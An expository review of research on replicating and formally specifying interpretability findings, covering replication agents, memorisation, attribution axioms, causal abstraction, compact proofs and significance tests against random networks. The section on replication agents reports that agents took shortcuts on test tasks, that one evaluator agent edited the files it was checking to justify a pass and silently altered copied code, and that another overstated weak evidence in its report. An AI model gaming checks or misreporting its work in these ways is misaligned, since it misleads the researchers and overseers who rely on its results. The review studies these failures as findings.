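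In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) trained an agent specifically for replication. They built a set of 310 tasks, called Replica, from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its uses in science. In each task, an agent gets a paper with one results figure removed and has to recreate the figure by running experiments. It has one hour and a seventh of a high-end GPU, so it often has to run a smaller version of the original experiment.

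Their agent, Faraday, is a fairly small model that gives instructions to a much larger one, OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On papers from fields outside its training, Faraday scored higher on 60% of tasks than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 working alone. When the researchers read the attempts where Faraday won by the most, they found that the other agents had often taken shortcuts. One figure shows a test of whether skills that an agent learns while exploring a video game help it with new tasks. Faraday ran the exploration and then tested the skills, while Claude wrote a library of skills by hand, including some that solved the test tasks.

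An AI judge produced these scores using a separate scoring guide for each task, and its rankings agreed only weakly with those of human experts. The agreement was 0.19 on a scale where 1 means two rankings are identical and 0 means they are unrelated. Two experts scored 0.30 with each other, so the task is hard for humans as well. Falck and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which two versions of the judge disagreed, so agreement on ordinary tasks may be higher. In another test, people preferred Faraday to both rivals in 29 of 41 cases, but the researchers chose cases where the judge had already rated Faraday much higher.

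The scoring also makes Replica a poor model for checking doubtful findings. Two of its five criteria reward resembling the published figure and supporting the paper's claim. An agent that honestly found no effect would probably lose marks on both, even if the paper was wrong. A scaled-down experiment can show whether an effect appears, but not whether a reported 0.66 should have been 0.72. Falck and colleagues did run eight tasks at full scale, with up to eight hours and eight GPUs each. Faraday beat Claude on five of them, according to the same judge.

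Agents also need supervision when they check other people's work. In early trials, MechEvalAgent sometimes edited the files it was evaluating to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. When told to copy and rerun code exactly, it occasionally changed the copy without mentioning it. The researchers nearly eliminated the problem by restricting its file access and tightening the instructions. Anyone who relies on an agent's rerun should compare the code it ran with the released code.

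### Matching a published finding from memory

An agent may also have the answer before it starts. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 to explain what each component of a circuit does. They gave it the components and 20 example prompts, and it designed its own patching experiments. It did fairly well on six circuits from published papers, with GPT-5 judging whether its explanations matched the human ones.

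Then the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, without letting it run any experiments. It listed heads by layer and number, along with their roles. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of remembering the circuit. For another task, in which a model tracks which object is in which box, Claude didn't claim to know the paper but guessed an algorithm much like the published one.

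Nothing in the agent's ordinary work revealed this. It didn't mention that it recognised the IOI task, it mostly avoided the original paper's terms, and it still made mistakes. A researcher who saw only its experiments and conclusions would probably have thought the result was an independent replication.

To find out how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments. They mixed each real result with a shuffled version:

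$$(1 - \alpha)\cdot \text{real result} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled result}$$

Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Mary" and the shuffled value is 0.1. The agent receives 0.45 at $\alpha = 0.5$ and only the shuffled value at $\alpha = 1$. An agent working purely from memory should do equally well at every setting. This agent's accuracy dropped sharply once $\alpha$ exceeded 0.7, so it was using the evidence. Below that level its accuracy barely fell, but the test can't show whether this was because it could still detect the pattern despite the noise or because it filled in what was missing from memory.

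Memory may also explain a result in *The Story is Not the Science*. One agent tried to repeat the IOI work and built a circuit that kept −4.2% of the model's performance, so it slightly favoured the wrong name. The agent still concluded in its report that the evidence "strongly supports" the hypothesis. The researchers suspect that the agent remembered the published conclusion.

The published answer isn't always a good standard for scoring an agent. Tigges and colleagues labelled one head in Pythia-160M a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. The agent didn't consistently find this pattern. When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of them. Scoring the agent on agreement with the paper would have counted a reasonable doubt as an error.

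They suggest a test that needs no published answer. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly change the model's output, so a good grouping puts interchangeable heads together. The groups in the original papers scored between 0.02 and 0.21, and random groups scored between −0.28 and −0.18. The agent's groups usually scored in between. The test can't show whether the agent has described a group's job correctly, but remembering a paper's wording won't improve the score.

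Another option is to change the experiment so that no published answer exists. Falck and colleagues tried this with 20 altered tasks, which used a new dataset or tested a different claim. Faraday scored higher than GPT-5.5 on 19 of them, although nobody had checked the judge's scores against human judgments on tasks of this kind. For a circuit, one could retrain a small model with a new random seed and ask the agent to explain the retrained model. A match with the original paper would then be evidence that the finding replicates.

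### Reviewing that continues after publication

Many checks of interpretability work never become papers. Lan and colleagues describe a researcher who retested the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, which swaps in activations from other inputs that should make no difference if the explanation is right. The circuit recovered only a fraction of the original logit difference. The researcher reported this in a comment on a blog post, so people who read only the published paper won't see it.

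Lan and colleagues propose a public platform where such results would stay linked to the claims they concern. Researchers could post a failed rerun, a partial result or a question about a single chart at any time, along with the code. Others could continue the work and get credit for it. Over time, the community would turn recurring lessons into guidelines that link to the supporting experiments. Lan and colleagues want the platform to complement peer review.

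They also describe how an audit might begin. The auditor defines the behaviour to be tested, then records the exact model checkpoint, tokeniser, random seeds, hardware, code version and evaluation data, so that any difference in the results can be interpreted. This would prevent many of the problems people have when rerunning code, especially if the auditor also records library versions and loading options. However, fixing every setting only makes the original number easier to reproduce. To find out whether the finding depends on a start token, the auditor has to reproduce the number first and then change that one setting.

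The platform doesn't exist yet, and Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it would be less useful without active users. Researchers currently gain little by checking other people's work. Lan and colleagues propose public profiles that display researchers' reviews and contributions, and hope employers will come to value these as they value a record of published code. That may be too weak an incentive for careful reimplementation, which took Miller a long time, though it also produced a library. Rerunning code takes less effort, and agents could do much of it, but someone still has to read what they did.

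An open platform would also attract spam and poor arguments. Lan and colleagues suggest using verified experts, voting and AI filters to limit these, but all three need people to run them and could favour established opinions. Regulators would need to know who controls the guidelines before relying on them. For the largest models, exhaustive testing could require more computing power than anyone will pay for, so reviewers would have to choose which claims to check.

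## What does a mathematical specification settle, and what does it leave open?

To judge whether a program computes the right thing, an auditor needs a statement of the goal that doesn't depend on the program. The published equation served this purpose for ROME.

The simplest kind of mathematical specification is an equation for one method. Researchers can also write down conditions that every acceptable method must meet, define what it means for a network to follow an algorithm, or prove that an explanation accounts for a network's accuracy.

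### Axioms for attribution

An attribution axiom is a property that a method must have whatever model it explains. The best known is completeness, which requires the features' shares to add up to the change in output between the baseline $b$ and the input $x$:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(b)$$

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists 17 axioms and uses a simple curve to show why completeness matters. The function $1 - e^{-5x}$ rises steeply and then flattens out, increasing by 0.993 between a baseline of 0 and an input of 1. Gradient×Input multiplies the input by the slope at that point, where the curve is almost flat, so it attributes only 0.034 to the feature. A reader can see without running an experiment that the method misses nearly all of the change.

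A few axioms together can leave only one possible way to divide credit among features. Suppose a model computes $2x_1 + x_1x_2$, both inputs are 1 and both baselines are 0, so the output rises from 0 to 3. The term $2x_1$ contributes 2 points, which all go to $x_1$ because a feature that makes no difference must get no credit. The term $x_1x_2$ contributes 1 point, which the two features must split equally because they are interchangeable in it. A feature's credit for a sum must equal the total of its credits for the terms, so $x_1$ gets 2.5 and $x_2$ gets 0.5. Lloyd Shapley's 1953 theorem extends this argument to any number of features. Integrated gradients has its own uniqueness theorems and gives the same two numbers here.

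These theorems apply only after the analyst has chosen a baseline, which is the most contested choice. If the baseline for $x_1$ is 1 instead of 0, only $x_2$ differs between the baseline and the input. The output rises from 2 to 3, so $x_1$ gets a share of 0 and $x_2$ gets 1. All the axioms still hold. Sarpong and Commey give a similar example and treat the two results as answers to different questions. Shapley's theorem likewise takes as given what the model predicts when a feature is missing, and the versions of TreeSHAP differ on this.

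Axioms can still rule out some versions. Implementation invariance requires two models with identical outputs to receive identical attributions. Path-dependent TreeSHAP violates this axiom, as the two lending trees showed. But Sarpong and Commey cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can combine linearity, completeness and a requirement similar to faithfulness, so choosing a method means deciding which of these to give up.

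### When does an algorithm describe a network?

Circuit researchers want to claim that a network carries out particular steps. Causal abstraction, a theory developed by Atticus Geiger and colleagues, gives that claim a precise meaning. The researcher writes down a simple algorithm, pairs each of its intermediate variables with some of the network's activations, and checks that changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the matching activations in the network.

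Suppose a network adds three numbers, and the hypothesis is that it adds the first two to get $z$ and then adds the third. For 4, 5 and 6, $z$ is 9. If we use this 9 as $z$ in the calculation for 1, 2 and 3, the algorithm gives 9 + 3 = 12 instead of 6. We then copy the activations paired with $z$ from the network's run on 4, 5, 6 into its run on 1, 2, 3. If the hypothesis is right, the network should also output 12.

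This is activation patching with a prediction attached, and it is a demanding test because 12 isn't the answer to either of the original sums. The usual score is interchange-intervention accuracy, the share of input pairs on which the network $N$ and the algorithm $A$ agree after the swap:

$$\mathrm{IIA} = \Pr_{x,\,x'}\big[\,N_{h \leftarrow h(x')}(x) = A_{z \leftarrow z(x')}(x)\,\big]$$

Here $h$ stands for the activations paired with $z$, and $x'$ is the input that supplies the new value.

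### Turning an explanation into a guarantee

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, went further and used explanations to prove how well a model performs. They wrote programs called verifiers. A verifier $V$ takes the model's weights $\theta$ and an explanation $\pi$, and returns a number that can never exceed the model's true accuracy:

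$$V(\theta, \pi) \le \mathrm{accuracy}(\theta)$$

The verifier's lower bound on accuracy must hold even if the explanation is wrong, so a bad explanation can make the bound weak but not false. A verifier that always returns 0 is valid but useless. A verifier that checks every possible input gives the exact accuracy but takes the longest. A good explanation should allow a bound close to the true accuracy with much less computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) value the method in *Evaluating Explanations* because it tests accuracy and simplicity together.

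One way to get such a bound is to build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly. Suppose that on some input the idealised network scores the right answer at least 5 points above any other. If the verifier can show that the real network's differences from the idealised one reduce that gap by at most 3 points, the real network must also be right. If it can only show that they reduce the gap by at most 6 points, the input doesn't count towards the bound, even if the real network gets it right.

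### Two explanations of the same small network

The clearest test of this approach is the dispute that Lan and colleagues described, in which two teams gave contradictory accounts of one mechanism in a network with a single hidden layer. The network's task is to combine permutations. A permutation of five cards is a way of rearranging them. There are 120, and doing one after another always gives one of the same 120. Mathematicians call a system like this a group. The network receives two permutations, $a$ and $b$, and is trained to output the single permutation that has the same effect as the pair.

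Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, claimed that the network uses matrices. Representation theory assigns each permutation a matrix so that multiplying the matrices matches combining the permutations. In their account, the network looks up the matrices for $a$ and $b$, multiplies them, and scores each candidate answer $c$ by how close undoing $c$ comes to cancelling the product. For the main type of matrix they found, the score is the number of cards that return to their original places, minus one. The right answer returns all five cards and scores 4, while any other answer returns at most three and scores at most 2.

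Their evidence was strong. Two patterns predicted by the theory explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's 120 outputs, and keeping only those patterns reduced the loss on test problems by 70%. The tables that turn permutations into vectors could have had 120 independent dimensions but had only 17, the number that the two types of matrix require.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the same setup and concluded that the network works by elimination. The set of all permutations that send card 1 to position 5 is an example of a coset. In their account, a neuron that tracks this set receives one number from each input permutation, and the two numbers cancel exactly when the combined permutation belongs to the set. If the numbers are 4 and −2, the neuron fires, and the network can rule the set out. Neurons can't output negative numbers,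 so other neurons with the signs reversed handle negative sums. There are 25 such sets, one for each pair of a card and a position, and knowing which ones are ruled out identifies the combined permutation.

They also had good evidence. Almost every neuron took only a few distinct values, which matched the cosets, and experiments that altered the network did not contradict the account. Both teams released their code. Stander and colleagues warned that it is very hard to be confident in one's conclusions, even in such a simple setting.

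Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, showed that both teams had described the neurons correctly. With four cards, each permutation corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron whose corners are numbered 1 to 4, and each rotation or reflection is a matrix. If a neuron measures how high corner 1 ends up, its value comes from the matrix, as Chughtai and colleagues said. But corner 1 can end up in only four places, so the neuron takes at most four values, and the permutations that send the corner to the same place form a coset, as Stander and colleagues said. With five cards, the shape has five corners and needs four dimensions. Wu and colleagues proved that a function fits both earlier descriptions exactly when it has this form.

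They also worked out how the neurons combine, which neither earlier account had fully explained. A complete circuit needs at least one neuron for every pair of corners. This explains why networks in the earlier results learned one type of four-dimensional matrix much more often than another. The common type needs five corners and 25 neurons, while the rare one needs ten corners and 100 neurons.

### What the proofs added

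Wu and colleagues then trained 100 networks on the five-card problem and wrote one verifier for their combined explanation and another for the coset explanation. Trying every input showed that the networks were always right. The coset verifier could guarantee only 0% accuracy for each network. The verifier for the combined explanation guaranteed 50.4% on average and ran about three times as fast as trying every input.

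That average combines bounds near 100% for about half the networks with bounds of 0% for the rest. When the researchers inspected the weights, they found that 55 networks fitted their explanation, with an average bound of 91.7%. The other 45 added almost nothing to the overall average, since 55% of 91.7% is already 50.4%. In some of those 45, the neurons in a circuit didn't all measure the corners along the same direction. In others, some pairs of corners had no neuron.

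Rerunning either team's code would not have revealed this. All 100 networks had the properties that both earlier papers reported, so the original measurements would presumably have looked fine on the 45 networks that nobody fully understood.

Repeating the experiments would also have been misleading. Wu and colleagues ran Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network for which the coset explanation could not be right, and the results were in the same direction as before. The interventions might have refuted a wrong explanation, but passing them was only weak evidence that an explanation was right.

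The 0% bound doesn't refute the coset account, however. Wu and colleagues wrote that verifier themselves and had to assume the worst case wherever the original account left something open. They acknowledge that some of these assumptions may have been more pessimistic than necessary. The guarantee also had little practical use, because trying all 14,400 pairs of permutations took about two seconds. Attempting the proof was useful because it exposed the gaps in the explanation.

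Later theory supports the reconciliation. *Sequential Group Composition* (2026) describes the two accounts as unified, and its mathematical construction has a property essentially equivalent to Wu and colleagues' main claim. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) analyses the training process to explain why networks learn such matrices for any finite group.

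### Several explanations can fit the same definition

The group dispute ended well because the two accounts were compatible. Often they are not, and a formal criterion may accept both.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a small network that copies its input, which is 0 or 1, into two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. The output is always correct whether we keep both nodes or set one of them to zero. Three circuits are therefore perfectly faithful (A alone, B alone, and both together), and choosing the smallest leaves a tie between A and B.

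An extra intervention distinguishes the tied circuits. If the input is 0 and we force A to 1, the network outputs 1, but a circuit containing only B predicts 0. Only the circuit with both nodes predicts every such result. The IOI circuit's backup heads create a similar redundancy. In a large network, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions will distinguish the candidate circuits.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites an exhaustive study of toy models by Méloux and colleagues, separate from their work on redrawn prompts. They found many incompatible explanations of the same behaviour, both as circuits and as high-level algorithms, even in random networks. Many incompatible circuits remained after they required each circuit to be both faithful and minimal.

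Another weakness of causal abstraction is that researchers must choose how to map the algorithm's variables to activations. Suppose the hypothesis is that a network works out whether its input contains an odd number of ones. An untrained network will usually produce a different activation vector for every input. If the mapping can take any form, it can list which vectors came from odd inputs and which from even ones. The variable then seems to be present in the network, even though the mapping computed it. Sutter and colleagues proved that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations for random networks. A high score therefore means little unless the researcher also restricts the mapping, for example to linear functions, and defends that restriction.

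### Explaining networks that have learned nothing

The title refers to a real dead salmon, which researchers put in a brain scanner in 2009. They showed it photographs of people in social situations and found places in its brain whose activity seemed to track the emotions shown. They had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. If each of 1,000 tests has a 5% chance of a false alarm, we should expect about 50 false alarms.

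Researchers have found plausible saliency maps, sparse autoencoder features and circuits in networks with random weights. Anyone who runs the same code on the same random network can reproduce these findings, even though the network has learned nothing for them to explain.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes a simple test. The analyst runs the whole method on $B$ randomised copies of the network and counts the number $k$ that score at least as well as the trained one. The p-value is

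$$p = \frac{1 + k}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, $p$ is 1/21, or about 0.048. If two match it, $p$ rises to 3/21, or about 0.14.

The paper applies this to probes, which are small classifiers trained to read information from activations. At every layer of the language model BERT, probes could tell positive film reviews from negative ones far better than chance. But they did not do significantly better at any layer than probes trained on 100 randomised copies of BERT. A random network still gives different words different vectors, so a probe can learn which words tend to appear in positive reviews. The probe's accuracy is therefore no evidence that training put the information there, though this doesn't mean that BERT ignores sentiment.

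Another finding passed the test but looked much weaker. Probes can predict the coordinates of places from the activations of Pythia-160m, and some researchers take such results as a sign that language models contain a map of the world. The word embeddings explained about 45% of the variance before any layer had processed them. Randomised layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, probes predicted coordinates clearly better from the trained model than from its randomised copies, but most of the geographical information was already in the embeddings.

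Beating a random network is a low bar, as the paper acknowledges. Its broader proposal is to treat every explanation as a statistical estimate. The researcher states which questions $q$ the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation are allowed, and how to measure an error $D$. The best explanation $e$ is the one with the lowest average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\ e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

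Faithfulness and interchange-intervention accuracy both fit this formula, with different choices of question and error. In the example with nodes A and B, three circuits have zero error if the questions cover only normal runs, but only one does if they also cover forced values. A researcher who can't separate the candidate circuits should report all of them. Researchers can test only a finite sample of questions and prompts, so the result needs a margin of error.

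A mathematical specification makes disagreements easier to locate, but it doesn't determine which questions to ask. Researchers could choose the questions on which their preferred circuit performs best. The paper allows this and calls only for researchers to report which questions they chose.

### What Certified Circuits guarantees

*Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) formally treats one of these uncertainties, the choice of examples. Its method works with any circuit-finding algorithm and a set of examples. It deletes each example with probability $p$, runs the algorithm on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. A component goes into the certified circuit if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, with a margin for sampling error. If it is missing from more than that share, the method certifies it as outside the circuit. Otherwise the method abstains and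 leaves the component out.

The guarantee covers every dataset that differs from the original by at most $r$ additions, deletions or substitutions, where

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

For image models, Anani and colleagues usually set $p$ to 0.6 and $\tau$ to 0.95, which gives a radius of 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single image. The largest radius they report is 59. Reaching that radius at the same $\tau$ would require deleting about 99% of the examples in every run, which is feasible only with a large dataset. The guarantee holds with 99.9% confidence for a fixed model and algorithm, if the order of the examples doesn't matter.

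The theorem's claim that a certified decision will not change within the radius is slightly too strong. Suppose the algorithm includes a component whenever at least one of six images remains. With $p = 0.6$, this happens in $1 - 0.6^6$, or 95.3%, of runs, so the method certifies that the component is in the circuit. Removing one of the six images from the dataset lowers the figure to $1 - 0.6^5$, or 92.2%. That is below the threshold, so the method abstains and the component drops out.

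The formula does guarantee that most runs will still agree with the original decision. A single edit can change the share by at most $1 - p$, or 40 percentage points, so a component that started above 95% stays above 55%. A reader can calculate this gap without running the code.

The results are encouraging for language models. On IOI, the certified circuit kept 12.9% of GPT-2 small's edges and the ordinary one kept 30%, and both got every test prompt right. The procedure took only about 2.4 times as long as running the basic algorithm once. The image results are harder to interpret. On one difficult set of photographs, the certified circuits scored 94% and the full model 7%, but the researchers tested each circuit only on images of its own class. A circuit that always answered "crocodile" would therefore score 100% on the crocodile images.

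Certifying that a circuit is stable also doesn't show that it is correct. An algorithm that ignored the examples and always returned the same edges would easily pass. The certificate does address the instability that Méloux and colleagues measured when they redrew prompts.

### Two proposals for partial specification

Most researchers will not write proofs, so two groups have proposed shorter forms of disclosure. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (May 2026), Lin and Liu asked researchers to state what must be true for their experiments to support a causal claim. Sarpong and Commey published a checklist for attribution studies in July 2026.

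| | Attribution checklist | Identification assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Applies to | studies that report feature attributions | papers that make causal claims about a network |
| Main question | What exactly did you compute? | Why does the result support the claim? |
| Typical entry | "blurred baseline, straight path, 200 steps" | "patching does not activate a parallel circuit" |
| How a reader checks it | recompute the number | test the assumption, or judge whether it is plausible |

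The checklist's ten items cover the model and the score being explained, the features, the baseline, the meaning of a missing feature, the path or sampling method, the axioms, the approximation error, a sanity check, a measure of quality and the known weaknesses. One item also covers whether researchers took absolute values or rescaled the results. That information might have explained why Peter and colleagues' two tools disagreed about integrated gradients.

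The checklist still has gaps. It has no item for the name or version of the software. One of the model answers explains a credit score using 1,000 background examples and reports no sampling error. The calculation is exact only for those examples, which the answer doesn't identify.

Lin and Liu ask authors to say in the abstract whether their claim is causal, name the strategy that supports it, list the assumptions in a numbered section, give a test or possible counterevidence for each one, and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. A faithfulness score of 87% doesn't establish any of the three assumptions they suggest for the IOI circuit: that the circuit includes every route by which the model does the task, that patching doesn't activate other routes, and that the logit difference captures the behaviour.

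Their evidence that authors neglect such assumptions is weaker than it looks. None of the ten papers they selected and searched had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed the assumptions partially. They also report finding no such section in another audit of 30 papers, but the coders in that audit saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, so they would not have seen a section in the main text. They are wrong that Wang and colleagues never engaged with the problem of parallel routes, since Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads and designed a completeness test partly because of them. It would be more convincing to make the weaker complaint that Wang and colleagues didn't state the assumption in one place where a reader could find it.

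The checklist is easier to adopt because most of its entries are facts the analyst already has. Listing assumptions takes judgement, and authors could copy the same three into every paper, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. But listing them addresses the more serious kind of error. Even if Stander and colleagues had filled in the checklist perfectly, readers would not have known that the interventions would also succeed on a network that worked differently. Neither proposal would have revealed the fault in ROME, because its published formula was correct.

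### What full specification costs

Some forms of specification take little time. Twenty randomised copies are enough for a significance test at the 5% level, and some kinds of randomisation need at most one pass through the model. The checklist takes up perhaps half a page.

Compact proofs take far more work, mostly human effort. Wu and colleagues needed a nearly complete account of a network with one hidden layer, and even then they covered only about half of their networks. A verifier has to assume the worst case for everything the explanation leaves out. In deeper networks the resulting errors build up from one step to the next, which Gross and colleagues identify as a key obstacle. No explanation of GPT-2 is anywhere near complete enough for such a proof, and the IOI circuit covers only one kind of sentence.

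A more basic problem with exploratory work is that the researcher doesn't yet know what to specify. Stander and colleagues got the idea of cosets by looking through weights and activations until a histogram of one neuron's values showed a few sharp peaks. They could not have listed the assumptions behind a coset explanation before thinking of one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts such work from its recommendations, and Lin and Liu exempt papers that make no causal claim.

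A paper should not present an exploratory finding as a tested one. A researcher who writes the specification after seeing the results can choose the metric, prompts and allowed explanations to fit the results, perhaps unintentionally. With small networks, researchers can fix this by training new ones and testing the finished specification on them. A large language model usually has only one set of weights, so researchers can at most hold out some prompts and interventions until they have written the specification.
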